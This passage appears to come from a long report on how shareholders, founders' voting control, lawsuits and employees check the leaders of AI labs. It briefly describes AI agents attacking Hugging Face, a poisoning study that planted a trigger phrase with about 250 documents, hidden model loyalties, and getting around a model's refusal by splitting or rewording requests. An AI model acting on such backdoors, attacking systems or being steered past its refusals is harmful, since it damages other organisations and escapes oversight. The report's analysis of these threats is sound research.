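Shareholders can sell without anyone's permission, and a falling price hurts a chief executive whose wealth is in shares. Zuckerberg's salary is $1 a year, and Musk's at SpaceX is $54,080. In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion Class B shares that he can earn in stages as the company's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, provided the company also establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. He can vote the shares before he earns them. The award gives him a strong reason to care about the share price, but neither condition concerns AI safety.

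### Who holds the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes and roughly 13% of its shares, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI. The other 11 directors are all independent, and under ordinary Delaware rules they could dismiss him as chief executive. But he could then use his votes to replace them with directors who would reinstate him.

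Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of the votes, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who cannot use their votes to protect himself. If Page and Brin agree, they can replace the board and, through it, Pichai. If they disagree, the other shareholders can decide the matter. Founder control therefore makes Alphabet's chief executive easier to remove if the founders want him gone.

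Musk cannot lose his job at SpaceX without his own votes, because removing him takes a majority of the Class B votes. At the listing he owned about 5.22 billion of the 5.70 billion Class B shares:

5.22 ÷ 5.70 ≈ 0.92

If every other Class B shareholder voted against Elon Musk, they would cast only about 8% of the Class B votes, far short of a majority. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss him either, even unanimously. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called this provision "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

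The directors could vote against one of Musk's plans, but he can remove a majority of them at any time by signing a written consent. His control may also grow. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when their owners sell them, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. If other Class B shareholders sell, his percentage of the remaining votes rises.

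The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to the structure in a letter days before the listing closed (CII (2026)). Investors bought the shares anyway. Refusing to buy was probably their best chance to demand better terms, but a fund acting alone would have missed out on the shares without changing the terms.

### What outside shareholders voted for

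At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. It received 1.31 billion votes, with 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That is 26.5% support. *Meta AGM Results*, a post in the newsletter Mr. CorpGov, recalculated the results without Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, on the assumption that he had followed the board's recommendations:

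1.31 ÷ (1.31 + 3.65 − 3.42) ≈ 0.85

| Question at Meta's 2026 meeting | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give each share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results for each class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of how AI uses data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
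| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |

Zuckerberg outvoted outside shareholders on every question about their own rights. Stronger oversight of AI lacked majority support even among outside shareholders, who would also have comfortably kept him on the board. The only director to receive less than half of their votes was John Elkann, who had missed roughly a quarter of his meetings or more.

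Votes on proposals for reports on data use are weak evidence of how shareholders would vote if they learned that a model was dangerous. Some shareholders may have voted against a proposal because they thought the report would be useless, even though they agreed with its aim. Still, the results are no reason to expect Meta to become much more cautious if Zuckerberg lost control.

At Alphabet's meeting in June, a proposal for one vote per share also failed, with 31% of all votes and an estimated 96% of those not held by insiders. A proposal on the board's oversight of AI, listed by Boardroom Alpha (2026), failed too. Mark Roe, a legal scholar cited by Fried and Reiter, argues that the political forces that blocked progressive laws in the United States also blocked shareholders' attempts to make companies more socially responsible. If he is right, wider voting rights alone would not lead shareholders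 to protect the public interest.

### When the lab is part of a larger company

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then negotiated for years for more independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

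DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with, since they were asking Google to give up control it had already bought. Ben & Jerry's founders got their independent board written into the sale agreement. That board eventually lost its power too, but only after about 25 years.

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team in 2023. The combined lab's head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Pichai, who can demand information, overrule him or replace him without calling a shareholder vote. In this narrow sense, Hassabis is easier to restrain than any other frontier lab's leader. But Pichai's job is to run Alphabet as a business, and nobody above him is charged with protecting a mission. The arrangement would help if Hassabis became reckless, but Pichai could also overrule him if he wanted to delay a model.

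Selling shares also puts less pressure on an AI lab when the lab belongs to a larger company. Investors who sell Alphabet shares because they dislike how Google DeepMind treats safety also give up a stake in search advertising and cloud computing. SpaceX shareholders who sell because they distrust xAI also give up a stake in rockets and satellites. The parent company's share price reflects investors' opinions of all its businesses, so managers can easily attribute a fall to something other than concerns about the lab.

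### New limits on lawsuits and proposals

Texas changed its company law in 2025 in ways that favor managers, and SpaceX adopted the strictest version of several new rules. A shareholder or group must own at least 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue on the company's behalf. An Anthropic shareholder needs only about $2 million of stock to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

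Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that this is the kind of suit a controlled company most predictably faces, usually over a breach of directors' duties. SpaceX reports that a federal court has already enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company.

A group of shareholders that reached 3% would still find it hard to win. Texas law presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The group would have to overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A chief executive who carelessly released a dangerous model would probably defeat such a suit.

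SpaceX applies another 3% minimum to most shareholder proposals. The sponsors must also hold their shares for six months and solicit investors with at least 67% of the votes. At the listing, all shareholders other than Musk together had less than 18% of the votes, so no sponsor could reach 67% without soliciting Musk. By contrast, federal rules adopted in 2020 let someone who had held $25,000 of a company's shares for a year submit a proposal.

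SpaceX also requires shareholders to give up jury trials and, unless the company agrees otherwise, class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together. Most disputes must go to a Texas business court. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. According to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers expect challenges to these untested rules and think the ban on class actions could leave the company facing an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

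The federal government made this easier. In September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, announced that it would no longer hold up a listing because a company required its shareholders to arbitrate. SpaceX was the first major company to use the change when it listed its shares, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026). In November 2025, the SEC's staff also removed one obstacle to excluding shareholder proposals when it stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving them off the ballot in the 2026 season.

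Delaware, where Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic are incorporated, narrowed shareholders' rights in March 2025. Most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder are now safe from challenge if either disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders properly approve them. Previously, companies needed both approvals to get the strongest protection from the courts. Shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records now usually receive formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, and have a harder time getting emails. The limits on inspection matter more for AI safety, because shareholders often use inspections to find out whether they have grounds to sue.

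Some of these limits protect companies from abuse. A small shareholder can bring a weak suit in the hope of a settlement, and the other shareholders ultimately pay for it. But a threshold of $53 billion also stops strong suits by large pension funds.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was purely a nonprofit. In 2024, he sued to try to enforce its mission, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose and using it to build a business that enriched them. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

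His two main claims at trial were that OpenAI had misused money given for a particular charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that the defendants had gained something they had no right to keep (unjust enrichment). Reports of the damages he sought range from $134 billion to $150 billion, with the higher figure from Deseret News (2026).

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). They called the suit an attempt by Musk, who had founded xAI in 2023, to slow down a competitor.

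On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They did not decide who was right about the mission. The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors concluded Musk had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021.

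The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle on appeal, because when he learned of the plans is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

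The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether a donor can hold an AI lab to its founding purpose, but it does show how hard it is to time such a lawsuit. A company can drift from its mission over many years. A donor who sues at the first sign of drift may have little harm to prove, and one who waits for clear evidence may miss the deadline to sue.

Few donors could afford a lawsuit like Elon Musk's against OpenAI, and those who can may have interests of their own. Musk wanted to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose while running a rival company where no one is charged with protecting a mission. His motives do not make his legal argument wrong, but a check is unreliable if it depends on a rich competitor having a grievance.

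The lawsuit did not block the restructuring or replace anyone, but most of the inside evidence outsiders have about Altman's dismissal came from it. SpaceX shareholders would have more trouble making such evidence public, because if someone challenged an arbitration result in court, the parties would have to file their papers under seal as far as the law allowed.

### What founder control protects

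Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) argues that Zuckerberg's extra votes let the board and managers focus on the long term. The reasoning behind Anthropic's Class F share is similar. A founder who cannot lose a vote can spend money on safety research, or hold back a profitable model, without worrying that disappointed shareholders will replace him. Shareholder voting at Meta gives this argument some support, since few outside shareholders backed even modest proposals on AI.

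But founder control protects any spending the founder favors. Meta attributed 18% of its 2025 costs, or about $21 billion, to Reality Labs, its long-unprofitable headset and smart-glasses division. Zuckerberg could sustain that spending because nobody could outvote him. The same control would let him sustain a large safety program or a reckless race to build superintelligence. Meta's board recommended voting against all the AI proposals in 2026, so founder control did not add to the support they received from outside shareholders.

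Founders can increasingly get such terms. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to data Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. So did 41% of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Ritter's data also help explain why investors accept these terms. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves performance, because founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on more votes when investors are eager to buy. Share returns also don't measure harm to people outside the company.

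Founder control makes a lab depend more heavily on one person's judgment. It may prevent investors from pushing a cautious founder's lab to take more risks, but it also removes the main legal means of correcting a reckless or dishonest founder, just when investors, directors and the public might all agree that he should be replaced. Outside shareholders are an uncertain safeguard, but even the most profit-minded might want to replace a chief executive who was hiding serious problems from them.

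One compromise is to put a time limit on unequal votes. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends phasing them out over seven years, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. At a company that listed in 2026, founders would keep control until 2033, about three years after Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence.

A company could also let founders block a takeover while leaving the choice of chief executive to directors they do not elect. Anthropic comes closest to this through its trust, though the founders may be able to end the trust with employees' help. SpaceX did the opposite and took away its board's power to dismiss Musk.

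## Employees: resignations, refusals and whistleblowing

A founder with enough votes can ignore shareholders but still needs people to build and run the models. OpenAI's employees showed how much power this gives them in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and the board reinstated Altman. But they used that power to help the chief executive. Staff who have opposed a chief executive have had the most success with narrow demands that required the company to give up little.

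### What employees can do

| Action | What it can achieve | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing work | Delay or block a project | Skills the company cannot quickly replace |
| Leaving together | Force leaders to reverse a decision, or to go | Trust that others will leave too, and another employer |
| Open letter | Show staff how many colleagues agree, and embarrass leaders | Shared facts, and enough signers to make reprisals costly |
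| Reporting to authorities | Tell outsiders what the company is doing | Protection from dismissal, and an authority able to act |

A few employees can do a company a lot of damage by leaving if they are hard to replace. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Murati's new company, Thinking Machines, lost several key employees to OpenAI within about a week. They do not seem to have left over safety, but the case shows how easily such people find work elsewhere, which makes their threats to resign credible. It also means that those who resign may carry on the same dangerous work at a less careful company.

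Employees also need to know what their colleagues think. A researcher who believes she is alone will probably keep quiet, even if half her team privately agrees. Resignations don't always help, because outsiders often cannot tell why somebody left. Tech Brew (2026) reported that when Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left xAI in February 2026, they posted friendly farewells, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

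### Google and Project Maven

The best-known success came at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which was due to expire in March 2019. Pichai also published a set of AI principles in which Google pledged not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Fewer than 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees had signed the letter.

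The protesters had several advantages. They knew what the contract was for, could easily find other jobs, and were asking Google to give up little money. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although managers hoped for much more later. The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon hired other contractors and continued the program.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. Google did not need its employees' consent, because they had won only a policy that management could rewrite, with no contract or right to vote on military work.

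Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024, it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A sit-in is more disruptive than signing a letter, but other employees could see that they might now lose their jobs for opposing a contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024, five months after Altman's return, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published his case for state control two months later. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a planning document before sharing it with outside researchers for comment. He also said managers had been angry that he had sent directors a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security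 concerns had led to his dismissal.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, both left in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had gone, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

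These departures did not visibly change OpenAI's plans, but a dispute over the terms of leaving did. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a confidential agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

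Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former employees from their promises not to criticize it. This was the clearest win for staff at any frontier lab. The threat affected the savings of everyone who worked there, so even those who were not worried about AI had a reason to object. OpenAI could also drop the terms without delaying a product.

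In June 2024, 13 people signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes their main demand, that researchers be able to raise concerns inside a company and in public without fear of retaliation. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted staff to be free to go public if internal and anonymous reporting failed.

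The signers pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many dangerous things a lab might do are legal. With so little government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal, according to the Portland Press Herald (2024). The newspaper also reported that employees worried OpenAI was rushing the safety tests for its GPT-4 Omni model. They were able to object but could not delay the release, which went ahead on schedule in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

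Whistleblowers did get information out. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Altman about a test of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India that took place before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied the test, then retracted the denial after a former OpenAI employee's account became public. In a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, senators also asked whether OpenAI followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

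### Military work in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the signatories wanted the two companies to put aside their differences and stand together.

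The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter thought the government was pressing each company by making it fear that the others would give in. That strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This is why staff need shared information. If one lab refuses alone, it loses the contract to a rival, and the military still gets the technology. If every lab refuses, the Pentagon has to change its terms, build its own models or force a company to cooperate.

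The signers could not keep the companies united. OpenAI signed its own military deal the same day, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked rushed, and OpenAI added a more explicit limit on domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March because the company had agreed to the deal so quickly.

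Employees may deserve some credit for the new wording, but customers and the press had also criticized OpenAI, and the company kept the contract. The signers were asking their leaders to accept a much greater risk than the Maven protesters had asked of theirs, because the government had just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company that refused.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

Months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cited The New York Times.

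OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees seem to have been right about something important, but they had no power to stop the tests. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Congress. It is not public whether the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee heard about the warnings at the time.

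On July 28, employees of several labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a count of signatories from the day the letter appeared, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

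| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 91% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The same share of the 2026 workforce would be more than 9,500 people, but only 394 eventually signed the pacing letter. A larger workforce by itself makes it harder for staff to act together, although a few hundred people can still matter if they are the ones who train the models.

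Amodei himself signed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), so it was not really a challenge to the chief executives. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, it said it was "pacing model development", and Fortune (2026) noted that the phrase echoed the letter. The signers may have made a pause easier for Altman to defend. But the letter was probably not the main cause of the pause, because a written policy required OpenAI to slow down and the attack had embarrassed the company.

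Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI four months earlier, resigned in September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He also urged other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026), but no mass departure is known to have followed.

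Coxon had more effect on politicians. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm among lawmakers that week. Three senators who usually disagreed about AI backed the same bill, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify on October 5 about proposed safeguards (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

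It is harder to find any effect on Anthropic. Coxon probably did not change Amodei's mind. Days after the resignation, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)), but he had already signed the pacing letter in July. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was warning about where the race would lead, not exposing something the company had hidden.

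David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, left around the start of October. He argued in The Atlantic that the company's culture was "broken", that its trial-and-error approach to safety guaranteed occasional failures, and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it was still improving its safeguards. Robinson could now speak freely, but he no longer worked on the reports, and OpenAI may have lost an internal critic.

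### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the research firm that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust essential to their work. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. Korbak said a manager had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email.

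The three gave their side in a letter to the Foundation's safety committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the rules for the investigation changed as it went along. Wang writes that she had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

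OpenAI defended firing AI safety researchers as a response to a "breach of trust" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research. A lab has good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, and disappearing messages make that harder to check, but they are also an ordinary way to keep a conversation private. Without the messages or the full findings, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company punished misconduct or got rid of critics.

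How a dispute affects other employees depends more on whether they know the rules than on which side is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if people can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Careful employees will then avoid talking to auditors at all, even those the company has invited in.

The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information, and gave him until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. As members of the minority party, they could draw attention to the dismissals with a letter but could not reverse them.

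### What an employee has to lose

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that "superstakeholders", who include employees with equity, may threaten a lab's mission more than shareholders do. When OpenAI created its commercial subsidiaries, employees moved from the nonprofit to one of them and received equity, so they stood to gain if the business grew.

Suppose an engineer earns 4,000 shares in equal parts over four years, and each share is worth $500, for a total of $2 million. After one year she owns 1,000 shares. The chief executive wants to release a model that she thinks is unsafe, and the board is considering dismissing him.

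- If he stays and the price doubles, her full grant will be worth $4 million.
- If the board dismisses him and the price halves, it will be worth $1 million.
- If she resigns now, she keeps $500,000 in shares and gives up $1.5 million.

She has $3 million riding on the chief executive's survival, whatever she thinks of him. If she believes that resigning alone has a 1% chance of stopping the release, she is paying the equivalent of $150 million to stop it for certain:

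$1.5 million ÷ 0.01 = $150 million

If she leaves with 100 colleagues the company cannot replace, she gives up the same $1.5 million but may have an even chance of success. If another company offers to match her unearned shares, leaving costs her almost nothing. Microsoft made this offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023, when they wanted the chief executive back. Employees trying to restrain a chief executive would need a similarly rich backer, and a rival lab might not share their concern about safety.

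The Wall Street Journal estimated that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At Anthropic, employees also hold Class E votes, which may let them help the founders overrule the company's trust.

Employees sometimes resign even when it means losing money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity made him more believable. Shares can also make it easier to resign once employees can sell them, because an engineer with several million dollars in the bank can afford to leave. Anthropic's stock market listing may eventually put many of its staff in that position, though they would still lose any unvested shares if they left.

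### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law does not forbid. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate.

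For a report to be protected, the employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

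These are useful protections, particularly the briefings, which could give a board information that does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. But the act leaves out several groups and situations:

- An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may not count as a covered employee, and neither may a contractor.
- It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, the public or an outside safety group such as METR.
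- It covers disclosures, so it gives nobody a general right to refuse work that is dangerous but legal.
- A serious weakness may fall short of a catastrophic risk. The two employees who warned about monitoring at OpenAI might have struggled to show that 50 lives were in danger.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for talking to METR. Even if that was the reason, SB 53 would probably not have helped him unless he had also made a protected report.

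A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees when they tell Congress, federal agencies or people inside the company about security weaknesses or failures to deal with substantial dangers. Employers could not require them to waive these rights or to take disputes to private arbitration. The bill had apparently not become law by December 2026. It would expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and members would then have to reintroduce it.

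Securities law already gives whistleblowers some protection. Companies may not stop people from reporting violations to the SEC, which was the basis of the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. Staff at listed companies have further protection if they report fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's employees gained it when the company went public. These rules would help someone who knew that a chief executive had misled investors about a model's safety, but not someone who wanted to report a terrible risk that the chief executive had been honest about taking.

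### How long will leaders need their staff?

Leaders of the top AI labs still need people, even though AI already writes most of the labs' code. OpenAI had more than ten thousand employees in July 2026, and labs still compete fiercely for the best researchers. Even if AI does nine-tenths of the work, a lab will stop if the people who must do the rest all walk out.

Employees could lose much of their power over a chief executive well before he can do without them entirely. A chief executive who needs 700 employees has to keep the support of most of them, while one who needs only 20 can keep the most loyal and let the others resign. Their power could weaken while the lab is still hiring, and the chief executive might not realize how few people he needed until a strike failed.

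Automation can also limit what employees find out. People who write code notice when its purpose is strange, but someone who approves thousands of lines a day from an AI system may not. Staff can partly make up for this by reading the model's written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that such monitoring is getting harder, and quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

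AI systems might also refuse to help. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have needed to seize power. It instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This is meant to preserve the check that human refusal provides, and it could work well against an outsider or a junior employee.

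A model's refusal is a weaker check on the people who control training, since they can change its instructions and train the next model differently. A leader could also split a plan into tasks that each look harmless, or reword a request until the model agreed. Among a thousand employees, any one might decide to call a journalist, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to make much the same decision, so persuading or retraining that model wins over the whole workforce.

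Nobody has shown that a lab has built a capable model with a secret loyalty to its chief executive, but there is evidence that a few people can change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach models of very different sizes to produce gibberish when they saw a particular phrase. A saboteur would therefore not necessarily need more helpers to corrupt a larger model. But a lasting political loyalty would be much harder to teach and to hide.

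In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission and got around its review process. Two months later, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the instructions. Both problems were easy to correct because users could see them, but a hidden loyalty in a model that appeared only in rare situations would be much harder to find.

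### Keeping several people involved

After the first Grok incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the chatbot's instructions without review, and began publishing those instructions. Davidson and colleagues would also require review for training, code and access to unrestricted models, so that no executive could act alone. These rules help only if reviewers can refuse without losing their jobs, so the dismissals at OpenAI matter even if the company had good grounds for them.

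Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also want it to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. On-site auditors could see some of what staff see, and the chief executive could not pressure them by withholding shares. He might still be able to end their contract, so it would be better for the safety committee to hire them.

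The committee could also review any dismissal of safety staff before it took effect. Managers would have to show their evidence to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, but they could still remove a person who had leaked secrets. A lab could also let people keep their unvested shares if they resigned over a danger that the committee judged real. Employees would then lose less money by refusing, although some might exaggerate a danger to leave with their shares.

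Employee refusals are also a better check when people know whose refusal counts. *The Next Web's OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that a named team used to decide whether a model had become critically dangerous, and that unnamed senior people in the teams shipping the product now make that decision. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team. It could settle the matter by naming the people responsible and giving them direct access to the committee.

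## How public oversight compares

Unlike directors and shareholders, governments can fine a frontier lab, ban its products and order its executives to testify. In 2025 and 2026, public authorities learned a good deal about the labs but rarely blocked anything, and no lab lost its chief executive because of them.

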